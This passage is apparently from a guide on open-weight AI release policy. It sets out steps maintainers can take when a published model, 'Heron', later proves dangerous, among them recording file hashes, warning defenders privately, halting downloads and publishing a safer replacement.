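Suppose that a new test puts Heron in the red zone six months after publication. The maintainers cannot undo the release, but they can still reduce the harm:

1. They confirm the result and record the hashes of the affected files, so that others can identify them under any name.
2. They privately warn the people who can protect likely targets, such as the maintainers of vulnerable software. A detailed public warning at this point would also tell attackers which model to look for.
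3. They stop downloads and ask hosting services to remove copies and dangerous derivatives.
4. They publish a safer replacement and tell adapters and application developers why they should switch.
5. They report the incident if the law requires it, and explain publicly what happened once defenders have had time to act.

The UK AI Security Institute notes in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that stopping downloads can slow a model's spread and that a safer version can help make the old one obsolete. If people download Heron 1,000 times a day, removing it 20 days sooner prevents up to 20,000 downloads, though a determined attacker may already have a copy.

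The replacement has a similar limit, because honest users may switch if it works better, but an attacker will keep the dangerous version. The replacement must also be safe after tampering, since adding stronger refusals to a model with the same abilities would repeat the original mistake.

Maintainers can take these steps much faster if they prepare before the release. They need a contact at each major hub, a list of known adapters and someone already authorized to remove the files without waiting for a meeting. If they cannot name anyone who could protect the likely targets, they should count that against publishing the weights.
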